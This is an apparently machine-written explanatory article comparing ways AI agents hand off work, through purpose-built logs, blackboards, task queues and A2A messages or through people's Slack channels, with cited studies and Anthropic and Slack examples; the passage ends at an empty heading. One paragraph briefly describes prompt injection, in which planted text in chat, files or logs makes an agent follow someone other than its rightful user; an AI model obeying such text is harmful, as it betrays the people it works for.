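# Coordination between AI agents through a shared environment or through tools made for people

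## How agents pass work to one another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as web search or a code editor and acting on the results until it judges the task finished. When several agents work on one job, they have to pass findings, files and requests to one another. They can do this through a shared environment, a set of files, logs, task lists or databases built for agents that every agent on the team can read and write. They can also use human channels, the tools people already work in, such as chat, email, wikis, shared documents and issue trackers (programs in which a team lists its tasks and tracks the status of each). Builders disagree about which works better. The choice affects how much of a finding reaches the other agents, how long agents sit idle, and whether a person can see what the agents are doing.

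### Separate windows

Developers usually use several agents because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, is limited. Instructions, web pages, tool results and the agent's own notes all take up that space. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research product with a window of 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The lead agent saved its plan to outside storage at the start because the system would cut off any text past that limit.

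The lead agent divided the question, started subagents to work on the parts, and collected the results. Each subagent had its own context window and could read many pages and send back a few paragraphs, so the team took in far more than one window could hold. Anthropic found that a multi-agent run used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while an agent working alone used about 4 times as many.

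What an agent learns during a task stays in its own context window, and other agents can't use it until it is written down where they will read it. This is true even of copies of the same model, because their shared training doesn't include what each one learns during the task. When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains, unable to see that they were doing the same job.

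Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, a guide to using agents in the workplace chat program Slack, warns that agents also cannot see what people decide in private messages.

Coordination depends on the handoff, the passing of a task or an intermediate result from one agent or person to another. AI Engineer's *Multi-Agent Systems*, an online textbook chapter, describes a failure that occurs when a subagent investigates successfully but leaves its findings out of its reply, so no one else receives them.

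### Summaries and references

An agent can pass on a finding as a summary or as a reference, such as a file path or a link, that lets the recipient open the full version. A summary takes up little of the recipient's context window, but the recipient can't recover from it what the sender chose to leave out. A reference leaves nothing out, but the recipient needs access to the full version and has to open it.

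Anthropic recommends that subagents store code, reports and charts in an outside system and pass the lead agent only a reference, so that the content does not degrade through retelling. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents publish a short entry with files attached. The system saves a copy of each file at the time of publication, so later edits do not change what the entry refers to.

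A reference to a file still needs a useful summary so the recipient can decide whether to open the file. AI Engineer's chapter compares two reports on whether one program can accept another's data. The first gives only the conclusion that the two are compatible. The second specifies that the receiving program accepts the documented response for a successful request, includes the test output, and notes that the error responses remain unchecked. From two extra sentences, the recipient learns what to trust and what work is left.

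### One finding, four routes

Lecture slides from UT Austin include a sample instruction in which a lead agent tells a subagent to find out why a college's course schedule PDF no longer changes when staff edit the schedule. The subagent must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may not edit anything, and it must stop once it has one testable cause or after twelve minutes.

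The rest of the case is imaginary. A researcher agent discovers that the file of room changes is missing from a list in the build script, the program that makes the PDF. A change to any file on that list should trigger a new PDF. The researcher has also learned, though nobody asked, that old copies in people's browsers are not the cause and that the script for the exam timetable has a similar list, which the researcher did not check. A second agent, the fixer, must now write the repair, and a third, the tester, must test it.

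The researcher can return its result to a lead agent, and only that agent and any person watching its session will read it. The researcher was told to report a cause, evidence and a fix, so the remarks about browsers and exams are probably lost at this step. The lead agent then uses the result to write an instruction for the fixer, and later another for the tester. The tester therefore gets the researcher's findings secondhand and has no reason to look at the exam timetable. Mao and colleagues point to this loss, and add that once an error has spread, correcting it takes another round of delegation.

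The lead agent does most of the waiting. Anthropic's 2025 lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing, and could not steer them in the meantime. Mao and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on one long programming task and found that its lead agent spent 73% of the time waiting for subagents. They present this single task to illustrate the problem their own design is meant to solve, so the figure is no guide to the average. Some waiting is also unavoidable, because an agent cannot repair a fault before somebody has found it.

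The researcher can instead send the fixer a direct message. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for messages between agents, including agents built by different companies. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The foundation also oversees the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which connects an agent to its tools. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, explain the difference with the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The manager's agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's own stock system and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a price and a delivery time. The supplier's agent may offer a substitute.

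A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque: the sender gets no view of its tools, memory or plans. What the sender does get, under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, is

- an agent card, which describes what the other agent can do and how to reach it;
- a task, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed, failed or input required;
- messages, for requests, questions and progress reports;
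- artifacts, the outputs of the task.

Agents should return results as artifacts, because a client that loses its connection may miss messages. Both artifacts and messages can contain text, structured data, the raw bytes of a file, or a web address where the file is stored, so an agent can send either a file or a link to it.

In the schedule case, the researcher opens a task with the fixer and describes the cause. Both can read the exchange, but the tester cannot unless somebody gives it access or writes to it separately, because the specification requires each agent to show clients only the tasks they have permission to see. Whether the researcher mentions the exam timetable depends on its guess about what the fixer needs. If the guess is wrong, the fixer cannot look through the researcher's files, but it can ask, which puts the task in the "input required" state until an answer arrives.

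By default, an agent that sends an A2A request waits until the task ends or pauses for input. If the fixer then opens its own task with the tester, the researcher waits for the fixer while the fixer waits for the tester. Ghumare considers this default reasonable for an answer that takes five seconds but bad for a job that takes twenty minutes. A client can instead set the request to return immediately, then check back periodically, hold a connection open for updates, or register an address where the other agent can send them.

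In a shared environment, the researcher agent writes an entry in a common record instead of addressing a particular agent. The classic design is the blackboard, where specialists read a common record and add partial results to it. Mao and colleagues built a modern relative from an append-only log and a task queue. Agents can add entries to the log but can't change or remove any. The queue lists open tasks, and an agent that takes one marks it as claimed so that no other agent starts the same work.

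Here the researcher records the cause as a fact, with the evidence attached, and the browser theory as a failed idea, so that nobody tries it again. Mao and colleagues instruct their agents to state known limits and unfinished parts, so the entry should also mention the unchecked exam timetable. Every agent in the team can read all this, including one that starts tomorrow. The fixer claims the repair, and the tester can immediately start writing a test that edits a room and checks whether the PDF changes. The tester has to wait for the finished repair only to run the test, and the researcher doesn't have to wait for any other agent.

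The log still omits whatever the researcher did not consider worth recording, but the tester reads the researcher's own words rather than a lead agent's retelling. People may see none of the log unless somebody gives them access.

The researcher can also post in a channel made for people, such as the chat channel of the team that runs the college's website. Slack's *Platform newsletter July 2026* (2026) advertises a similar arrangement, in which a person tags Anthropic's Claude in a channel, and Claude reads the conversation, does the work, and posts the output where the whole team can see it. In the schedule case, the researcher writes two sentences, links to its evidence and tags the fixer. Every person and agent in the channel can read the post, so a colleague might reply that the college will replace the build script next month and a crude patch will do. The fixer would learn this through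 the other routes only if somebody copied it across.

The fixer then submits its repair as a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before anyone merges it. The tester runs its test against the proposed change and reports the result in the same thread.

Handing off work through chat also causes problems. A post has no required fields, so a researcher writing for human colleagues may well leave out the line number. Newer posts push the finding out of sight, and an agent that starts the next week has to search for it. Posting also doesn't prove that anyone has taken on the work. AI Engineer distinguishes between sending a request, receiving it and accepting the assignment, and an agent that nobody tags may neither receive the request nor accept the assignment. If the team wants a person's approval before the merge, the agents have to wait until that person is available.

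A channel that many can write to also exposes agents to the risk of prompt injection, in which text placed where an agent will read it makes the agent follow someone other than its rightful user. Such text can appear in files and log entries as well as in chat.

### The arithmetic of communication

Three agents can manage on almost any route. With more of them the traffic grows, and how fast it grows depends on the arrangement. If each of n agents sends its latest result to every other agent, each sends n − 1 messages, and a round takes

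n(n − 1)

messages in all. Mao and colleagues give this count for debate systems, in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Three agents exchange 6 messages a round. Ten exchange 90, and a hundred would exchange 9,900. If the ten agents each post once to a common record instead, there are 10 posts. A lead agent with nine subagents comes out close to the lower figure, with nine assignments going out and nine results coming back.

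However, the fall from 90 to 10 overstates the record's advantage, because it counts only writing. If every agent reads what the other nine have posted, each round still involves 90 acts of reading, and reading is what fills a context window. At 300 words a post, each agent reads 2,700 words a round and 54,000 over twenty rounds, whichever way the words reach it. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that one debate system got worse as the number of debaters rose, because their arguments filled the window.

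A record reduces how much agents read only if they can skip most of it. In the system of Mao and colleagues, an agent that consults the log sees only the entries added since its last visit, so it avoids rereading but still receives every new entry once. Short entries that link to the detail save more reading. Suppose an agent receives nine 300-word posts a round. If each post becomes a 30-word entry with the other 270 words in an attached file, and the agent opens one file, it reads 540 words instead of 2,700.

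Direct messages can include references too, so this saving comes more from selective reading than from records themselves. But a record also lets an agent look up something nobody thought to send it. In the schedule case, the tester might want the browser theory a day later, when a member of staff complains that the PDF is still out of date.

### Two questions that people run together

Disputes about where agents should work often mix two questions. One is whether agents exchange messages or share a record. A message goes to chosen recipients, while a record stays in one place for anyone with access, including agents that join later. The other question is whether the makers of the tool designed it for agents or for people. The answers combine freely:

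| | Made for agents | Made for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages** | A subagent's reply to its lead agent; an A2A request | Email; a private chat message |
| **Shared record** | An append-only log; a task queue; a common set of files | An issue tracker; a wiki; a shared document |

An issue tracker is therefore a shared record made for people. A public chat channel is harder to place in the table. People write in it as if sending messages, but the posts stay, and others can search them. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends making new channels public within the organisation by default, with a few security boundaries. Following this advice makes a team's chat more like a shared record.

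If a team of agents with a purpose-built log beats a team whose agents write to one another, the result alone doesn't show why. The log may have helped because its format suits agents, or simply because it is a record, in which case an issue tracker might have done as well.

Meiklejohn uses the CALM theorem, which Hellerstein and Alvaro set out for distributed computing, to give a reason to expect good results from records in general. According to the theorem, the parts of a program running on separate machines can reach a consistent result without coordinating if the program only ever adds information, but they have to coordinate if it must also retract information. A log that agents only add to therefore needs no coordination to stay consistent, whoever made the software. Meiklejohn notes that nobody had yet formally applied the theorem to language-model agents in print, and consistency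 doesn't ensure accuracy, since readers can agree on entries that are false. Claims on tasks do need coordination, because when two agents try to take the same task, there must be a way to decide which one gets it. In the queue that Mao and colleagues built, the first agent to claim a task gets it.

People disagree about where agents should pass work to one another. Some favor an environment built for agents, arguing that agents work best through logs, queues and files that let them publish at once, read selectively and avoid repeating one another's work. Others argue that agents belong in the chat and documents where people already make their decisions, because agents can learn from those decisions and people can see and correct what the agents do. A third group proposes a middle course, using the team's task board as the agents' common record, because it already gives each piece of work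 an owner and a state that people and agents can both read.

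## The case for an environment built for agents

People who favor a purpose-built environment argue that a chat channel lacks several things agents need. In the schedule case, the researcher might post "Found it, the room changes aren't in the build list." A colleague would understand this at once, but a program watching the channel couldn't tell whether the post reports a fact or a guess, or whether the fault still exists.

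In an environment built for agents, each entry has a labeled type, such as a finding, a failed idea or an open question. Each type has set fields, so software can sort entries and reject a finding that arrives without evidence. Only one agent can claim a task at a time, whereas in a chat channel two agents can post "I'll fix this" in the same second and both start work. A sender can address a message to one agent, one task or one saved version of a file, and learns if delivery fails. The current status of each task stays in one place after the agents that worked on it have shut down.

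People who shared a channel with several complex investigations by agents would also have trouble finding messages from their colleagues. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (2026), a complex security investigation by its agents can take hundreds of calls to a language model and generate megabytes of output. In one edited example, the agent in charge wrote eight notes in nine minutes about an alarm that proved false.

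### The original blackboard

The design these people have in mind is about fifty years old. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding spoken sentences and the first blackboard system. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly with a 1,000-word vocabulary.

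Speech is ambiguous at every stage. In a phrase such as "tell Bob rings", a listener may be unsure whether the first word was "till" or "tell" and whether the last was "rings" or "brings", which makes four possible readings. Ten such ambiguities would make 1,024. Hearsay-II therefore kept competing guesses open at the same time.

The researchers called these guesses hypotheses and placed them on the blackboard at separate levels, such as syllables, words and phrases. Each hypothesis had a label, the stretch of the recording it covered, and a credibility rating. The blackboard also held explicit links between hypotheses, so a program could go from a word down to the syllables that supported it. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman and Lesser, 1975) describes these links as a way to represent inferences and to handle competing partial solutions together.

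Separate programs called knowledge sources classified sounds, recognized words, parsed phrases, or predicted words that no program had yet detected. Each had a condition, which was met when hypotheses of a certain kind appeared on the blackboard, and an action, which could add a hypothesis or change an existing one. The word recognizer might respond to new syllables by posting both "till" and "tell", and the phrase parser might then respond to those words. Neither program needed any information about the other. A hypothesis gained credibility when it fitted both the sound and the hypotheses around it.

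At any moment, more knowledge sources could act than the computer had time to run, so a scheduler chose among them. *The Blackboard Is Back*, a blog post arguing for reviving the design, explains that the scheduler estimated how much each action would improve the interpretation and ran the most promising one. Hearsay-II could start from a word it had identified confidently and work outward into the unclear sound on either side.

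Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, drew a general model from Hearsay-II and other early systems. The model never became a formal specification, and Corkill, writing in AI Expert in 1991, attributes some of the confusion about what blackboard systems are to this. The confusion persists, since people now use "blackboard" for almost any file that several agents can edit. *The Blackboard Is Back* argues that most teams who use the word this way have rebuilt the shared store but left out the levels, the ratings and the scheduler. A reader then can't tell a checked fact from a guess because the entries have no ratings, and something other than a scheduler has to determine which agent acts next.

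### Language models at the blackboard

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) rebuilds the design with language models, including a counterpart to the scheduler. For each question, a model first creates several expert agents suited to the subject, which work alongside a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. The system randomly assigns each agent one of two open models, Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5. The agents have no individual memory and never message one another directly, so the blackboard stores all of the team's information.

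The work then proceeds in rounds:

1. The control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the blackboard and a short description of each agent, and picks the agents that will act in this round.
2. Each chosen agent receives the whole blackboard as its prompt and writes its reply there. The agents act in turn, so a later one can read what an earlier one has just added.
3. If the control unit has picked the decider, and the decider judges that the blackboard holds enough for an answer, it gives the answer and the work stops.
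4. Otherwise the control unit reads the changed blackboard and picks again, for at most four rounds.

The planner breaks a hard question into smaller ones. The critic points out errors and makes the responsible agents think again. The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and names the agents that wrote them. Those agents discuss the contradiction in a private part of the blackboard, and then each posts a new message in the public part. The cleaner deletes useless or repeated messages, so every agent has less to read in the next round.

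If one expert answers 12 to a counting problem and another answers 15, the critic might notice that the second expert counted three arrangements twice. If the critic misses this mistake, the conflict-resolver can bring the two experts together. Once both say 12, the cleaner can remove the old 15, and the decider answers 12.

If the rounds run out first, every agent gives an answer, and the system picks the one most similar to all the others. The score of an answer aᵢ is

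V(aᵢ) = the sum of sim(aᵢ, aⱼ) over every other answer aⱼ

where sim measures how alike two answers are. If identical answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, the answers 12, 12 and 15 score 1, 1 and 0, so the rule comes down to a majority vote.

Han and Zhang tested the system on MMLU (general knowledge), three reasoning tests (ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and a set about dates) and two mathematics tests (MATH and GSM8K). They compared it with single agents told to reason step by step and with three systems in which agents discuss or debate in a fixed pattern: Chateval, MultiPersona and Exchange-of-Thought.

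| System | Average score, six tests | Score on MATH | Tokens on MATH (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama agent | 74.6 | 62.2 | – |
| One Qwen agent | 80.1 | 76.4 | – |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 72.4 | 60.4 | 8.3 |
| MultiPersona | 77.0 | 65.8 | 2.2 |
| Chateval | 80.6 | 70.2 | 5.5 |
| Han and Zhang's blackboard | 81.7 | 72.6 | 4.7 |

On MATH, they also ran three systems that search for a good arrangement of agents before answering the questions. The best of these, MaAS, scored 70.8 and used 13 million tokens, most of them in the search.

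The blackboard had the best average and used fewer tokens than every rival except MultiPersona, but it led Chateval by only about one point and a single Qwen agent by about one and a half. The single Qwen agent won on MATH, probably because some of the blackboard's agents ran on Llama, which is much weaker at mathematics. The blackboard beat the single agent by 78.6 to 76.4 when every agent ran on Qwen, but lost by 58.4 to 62.2 when every agent ran on Llama. Access to one another's reasoning through a shared record helps agents less when that reasoning is poor.

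The cleaner deletes messages, whereas the log of Mao and colleagues is append-only. In a further test, the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, and the MATH score fell from 72.6 to 71.0. That is a difference of eight problems out of 500, too few to settle whether deletion is wise. The agents have no other memory, so if the cleaner deletes a correct message by mistake, all of them lose it.

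### Asking for volunteers and agreeing before acting

A lead agent that assigns work has to know which helper suits each job. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic when the helpers' knowledge is large or changing. The lead agent may give a task to a helper that lacks the information, and the helper has to attempt it anyway. When two helpers know about similar things, the lead agent has no good way to choose between them.

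Their system answers questions about large collections of data files without being told which files are relevant. A model groups the files by name, and a separate helper agent studies each group in advance. Another helper searches the web. When the main agent needs something, it posts a request on the blackboard, for example with the column names it expects to find. Every helper compares the request with the information it has and replies only if it can contribute. In one case, three of eight helpers replied, and together they covered all the files the question required. The replies go to a second board that only the main agent reads, so that helpers don't influence one another.

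Salemi and colleagues compared this with the same agents under a lead that picks a helper by name. Across three benchmarks, the average score rose from 24.0% to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6% to 31.4% with Claude Opus 4. They report a relative improvement over the best rival of 13% to 57%, but the 57% comes from a small model that went from 5.0% to 7.9%. The clearest gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro was on astronomy questions, where the score rose from 8.5% to 18.0%. The answers to those questions lay among 1,556 files, more than any lead agent could be expected to know well.

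On a sample of 50 questions, the volunteers took about as long as the assigned helpers and cost 1.8 times as much. Every helper reads every request, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reading rather than from the freedom to volunteer.

Sharing information is safer than acting on it. Two agents helping a traveller can each search for flights without harm, but if each books one, the traveller has two tickets. A shared record of what they find doesn't prevent this, because both may book before either has written anything down. In *CoAct* (2026), agents search and calculate independently and write short, decision-relevant messages to a shared memory, but they must choose an action together if it would change a shared or outwardly visible environment.

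*CoAct* reports that its method outperformed a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and a team with unstructured communication across mathematics, web research, financial analysis and assistance to users. The method also used tokens more efficiently than free discussion. Adding agents or using a stronger model did not always help. The improvement over unstructured communication supports the claim that format matters, although that comparison involved agents talking freely among themselves rather than in a channel where people also write.

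### Shared records in daily use

Claude Code has an experimental feature that lets several sessions work as a team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session, the teammates it starts, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. A task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. In the schedule case, the tester's final run would depend on the fixer's repair, so no teammate could claim the run until the repair was complete. Claude Code would then make the run available automatically.

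A teammate that finishes a task takes the next free one from the list. Claude Code locks the file while a teammate claims a task, so two teammates can't claim the same one. Users can also attach a small program that runs whenever a teammate marks a task as completed and rejects the change if, say, the tests fail, whereas posting "done" in a chat triggers no such check.

The mailbox is a file that other agents send messages to by name. Claude Code checks the format of each message, removes malformed ones, and returns an error to the sender if it can't write to the file. To reach five teammates, an agent must send five messages. The system combines a shared record for tasks with direct messages for everything else.

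Anthropic acknowledges the system's faults. Teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it until a person or the lead notices. The lock applies only to tasks, so two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. When a user resumes an old session, the task list is still there, but teammates that ran inside the lead's session are gone, and the lead may message agents that no longer exist. A purpose-built record can make a task's status exact and durable, but agents still have to update it correctly.

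Although Slack sells a chat program, its security engineers gave their own agents a separate record. According to Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (2025), their first version was a prompt of about 300 words that sometimes produced excellent reports and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. The engineers replaced it with a team of agents. A Director asks the questions, four Experts search different sources covering access, cloud systems, code and known threats, and a Critic checks what the Experts report.

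The Director first sends a question to all four Experts, later questions individual ones, and decides when to close the case. Its Journal has six types of entry: decision, observation, finding, question, action and hypothesis. The Director can give an entry a priority and cite evidence in it, and the software stamps each entry with the time and investigation stage. Every agent gets the whole Journal in its prompt, but only the Director writes in it, so it is closer to a leader's notebook than to Hearsay-II's blackboard.

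The Critic's score is the closest counterpart to Hearsay-II's credibility ratings. The Critic inspects the searches behind each finding, rates the finding from 0 to 1, and builds a timeline for the Director from the credible ones. Of 170,000 findings, about 26%, or roughly 44,000, scored below 0.5, the level at which Slack calls a finding plausible. The Director might otherwise have taken these findings, which the Critic rated weak or baseless, as facts. The Critic is also a language model and can misjudge findings, so these figures don't measure how often it was right. It was clearly useful in one investigation, where an Expert had judged the handling of a password or similar credential to be secure. The Critic saw that the credential was exposed, and the Director changed the course of the investigation.

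Slack passes no message history from one step to the next. Its engineers found that agents with too little shared information produce a disjointed investigation, while agents with too much lose creativity and tend to confirm what they have already read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), which counts Han and Zhang's system among several revivals of the blackboard, points out that changing which agents are connected doesn't settle who selects the information that enters an agent's context. The systems handle this selection differently. Han and Zhang's agents read everything in the public part of the blackboard, Salemi and colleagues' helpers read the requests but not one another's replies, and Slack's Director reads findings that the Critic has already sifted.

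### Whether the controller becomes a bottleneck

Most of these systems give one agent special authority, and critics object that the whole team then depends on it. This problem predates language models. STScI (2012), the institute that runs science operations for the Hubble Space Telescope, described a data-processing system whose controller had to know where to send every message. If a recipient failed, control of the entire system became ambiguous, and keeping and recovering control limited the system as much as the volume of observations did. STScI looked to the blackboard as a solution because programs that communicate through a common record don't need a controller to deliver their messages.

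A controller that only decides which agent goes next does less than one that carries every result, and it may not be necessary. When Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond, scores on three tests changed by about half a point or less, but token use was 2.9 to 4.5 times as high. Salemi and colleagues' volunteer agents also worked well but cost more. A team can therefore remove this bottleneck if it is willing to pay for agents to read material they may have nothing to add to.

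The objection is stronger where the controller also makes the judgments. In Claude Code, the lead can't hand over its role, and it sometimes decides that the team has finished while tasks are still open. Slack's Director chooses every question and writes every Journal entry. If it commits early to a wrong theory, all the other agents read that theory in their prompts. The Critic scores the Experts' findings but not the Director's decisions. Slack uses its most expensive model for the Director, which reduces the risk, but the other agents still depend on the Director's judgment.

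### One more system to watch

A separate environment also gives people another screen to check. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2*, the software vendor groundcover's account of a security agent at the company TRM, warns that engineers ignore anything that makes them open a new console. TRM's agent instead posts, asks questions and acts in Slack threads. A vendor's account of one customer is weak evidence, but people can't use a record to supervise agents if they never open it.

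In Claude Code, the person at the lead session can open any teammate agent's transcript, send the agent instructions or stop it. All the teammates' permission requests also go to the lead session. Anthropic acknowledges that this can cause friction and suggests approving common operations in advance, which reduces interruptions but also gives the person fewer chances to refuse. The task list stays on that person's computer, so colleagues elsewhere can't follow the work.

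Slack's engineers built a dashboard where staff can watch an investigation as it happens and inspect each call to a model. During on-call shifts, the engineers now supervise the agents instead of gathering the evidence themselves. This answers the objection, but the case is a favorable one because reviewing security alerts was already the engineers' main duty on call, which gave them a reason to open the dashboard. The staff who edit room changes in the schedule case would have no such reason.

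Supporters of a separate environment can answer that people don't need to see the working notes. The agents could keep the browser theory in their log and post a single message in the team's channel saying that the PDF is fixed and that the exam timetable may have the same fault. But an agent would have to judge which notes matter to people, and it could easily judge wrong. The colleague who knows that the college will replace the build script next month can only say so if the agents mention the repair before they finish it. In Anthropic's own mixed teams, people and agents work in the same threads so that anyone can pick up where another left off.

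## The case for working in people's chat and documents

In the schedule case, a colleague knew that the college would replace the build script next month, which no agent could have learned from the code. People who want agents to work in chat and documents think much of what an agent needs is information like this, which somebody has already written down for other people in a thread or in meeting notes. An agent that works in the same place can read it.

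Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, admits that conversation used to be a poor store of knowledge. In an interview with Anthropic, she recalls early Slack research that found people had to repeat themselves even though the answers were somewhere in the chat, because there was too much of it for anyone to make sense of. Agents can read far more than people can, and she suggests asking them why a team made a decision as well as what it decided. Anthropic gives a modest example from its own teams, where agents that can read meeting decisions don't suggest projects that people have already put aside.

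Working in the channel also lets people correct an agent in front of everyone who relies on it. Cat Wu, who heads product for Anthropic's Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that everyone in a channel can see Claude's work there and steer it. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes a channel where the company's marketing staff post documents for legal review. Claude reads each document first and tags a lawyer if something needs sign-off. In one review it flagged three items and minutes later resolved one of them using internal documents. Molly Villagra, the lawyer who set up the channel, replied that it could have checked all three itself and asked it to do so in future. Claude added this to its instructions for every later review, so her colleagues also benefited, which they would not have if she had corrected a private assistant.

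Private assistants also repeat one another's work. When two people use separate agents, neither can see what the other has asked for, so both agents may do the same task, just as the two subagents both researched the 2025 supply chains. Anthropic finds this duplication common in tracking metrics. One shared agent can track them once so that everyone sees the same numbers.

### How Anthropic runs its mixed teams

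Anthropic gave the fullest statement of this position in June 2026, in an account of its own practice. The account came out a day after the launch of Claude Tag, which puts Claude in Slack channels as an agent the whole channel shares.

Anthropic draws a handful of security boundaries, each around an entire Slack workspace and its meeting transcripts and document libraries. Inside a boundary, new channels are public by default and information is available to every person and agent. The company prefers this to setting access one document at a time because people and agents find it hard to work out who may see which item. Staff also have to make sure decisions reach a channel, a document or the meeting notes.

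Each team keeps one roster that lists its people and agents and what each is responsible for. One agent might analyze a project's data while another enforces the design standard. A written description of an agent's role lets colleagues elsewhere set up another of the same type. One engineering team added an agent to manage releases when its projects grew more complex.

People also write down an ambitious goal for the team and name the agents that may propose new work toward it. One internal tools team wanted to make product onboarding more helpful, and an agent suggested rewording the error messages that new users see. Anthropic reports that onboarding success rose measurably the following week, but doesn't say by how much.

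People review all of an agent's work at first, track which kinds of task it does reliably, and give it more autonomy on those after repeated successes. Where possible, the agent has a way to check its work before a person sees it, such as tests for code, a style guide for documents, or a second agent to verify it.

An engineering leader at Anthropic used this approach on a large backlog. One set of agents read every item, checked whether anybody was working on it, and scored the complexity of the unowned ones. Another set wrote code changes for the low- and medium-complexity items. People reviewed every decision, marked the ones that needed human judgment, and taught the agents to bring such decisions to them. A weekly report listed the agents' mistakes so that the agents could avoid repeating them. Over time the leader gave the agents harder changes and spent less time guiding them. Anthropic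 says its engineers supervised agents much more closely at first and have since had them handle 500 bug fixes independently.

As the agents did more, the leader's attention became the main constraint. He coached them to group their questions so that a person could answer them together, to repeat the key context, and to limit how many things each person saw at once. In the schedule case, the fixer might need to ask whether a crude patch is acceptable, and the tester whether to check the exam timetable too. Explaining the fault and asking both questions in one message would interrupt the team once instead of twice.

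Some of Anthropic's staff use an agent only to decide which messages to batch and which to pass on to people. Others limit how much work agents do in a day, so that people can review it properly and keep up skills they value. An agent that filters messages can misjudge what people want to know, as it can with a separate log, but in a shared channel a person who suspects this can at least read the thread.

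This account promotes a product, and Anthropic doesn't compare its teams with similar teams that work another way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that an internal version of the tool creates 65% of the product team's code. The figure shows heavy use, but the same agents might have written as much code from a task queue. DeLanghe says connecting the use of such tools to business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

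People at Anthropic don't always work in the open, either. Two of the three employees Todorova describes also keep private channels for working with Claude. DeLanghe thinks that once a company has restricted access to sensitive material, people move to private messages mainly because they don't like others seeing their half-finished work, and making channels public doesn't change that.

### From a mention to a result

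Agents in a chat channel usually pass work to each other with mentions. For example, the researcher agent might post the cause of the schedule fault and tag the fixer.

1. The chat program sends the fixer's software an event, a packet of data about the new message. Slack compares the service that does this to a bot's eyes and ears.
2. The fixer reads the thread, including the link to the evidence and the colleague's remark that the script will soon go.
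3. It does the work outside the chat, in its own copy of the code, and opens a pull request under its own account.
4. It posts the result in the thread, with a link to the pull request.
5. It mentions the tester, which raises another event and starts the same steps again.

The fixer uses its own account because several people may be directing it at once. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that no single person's permissions would always be the right ones for the agent to use, and that it may act long after the person who requested the work has logged off. An administrator therefore sets the agent's access for each channel.

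Before the fixer can mention the tester, it has to know that the tester exists and what it does. *SlackAgents* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework built at Salesforce, which owns Slack. Each agent runs as a separate Slack app, and a developer gives it a list of the colleagues it may call on, which can include people. The list contains each colleague's name, Slack identifier and description.

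Each agent also gets three tools for conversation. The first sends a message that mentions a colleague, for requests that the colleague can handle but the agent can't. The second ends the agent's turn until another message arrives, so the agent doesn't have to hold a connection open as it would with a default A2A request. The third lets the colleague fetch earlier messages in the thread if the request doesn't contain enough information. This reduces the information lost when a lead agent retells findings.

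Yao and colleagues show that agents can coordinate in Slack. In one demonstration, a customer service agent asks a logistics agent about an order, and the customer can also question the logistics agent directly. In another, the logistics agent must get approval from a verifier, either a person or another agent, before it uses a tool. If the verifier refuses, it gives a reason, and the logistics agent writes a new message instead of acting. Another agent watches a whole thread. It stays silent while two people discuss writing a survey of research on reasoning in language models, then offers recent papers when one of them asks for help. Yao and colleagues don't measure how often the agents succeed or compare them with agents that coordinate elsewhere.

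Claude Tag gives each Slack thread a separate session and a temporary cloud computer. For a long task, Claude posts a checklist and ticks off items as it works. Anyone in the channel can reply in the thread to redirect it or press a button to stop it. Anthropic warns that the thread can look frozen because Slack sends no notification when Claude edits the checklist.

A more serious weakness is that when someone mentions Claude partway into an existing thread, it receives only a window of the messages, and the system filters out replies from other bots. If another company's agent is the researcher and a person tags Claude as the fixer, Claude would start without the researcher's post, which it needs. Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical in a long thread.

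An agent working in people's messages can still be misled if it sees only part of a conversation. Hema Thanki, an employee at Anthropic, asked Claude to turn a thread of more than 15 messages into a short document for customers, and Claude produced a draft in about two minutes. According to Todorova, Thanki then noticed that the framing was skewed because Claude had worked from a truncated thread, so she pasted in the rest. She had a version ready for review after about 45 minutes and four drafts. She could see the error because she knew the conversation, but an agent that received the draft from Claude probably couldn't have seen it.

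### Coding agents in a channel of their own

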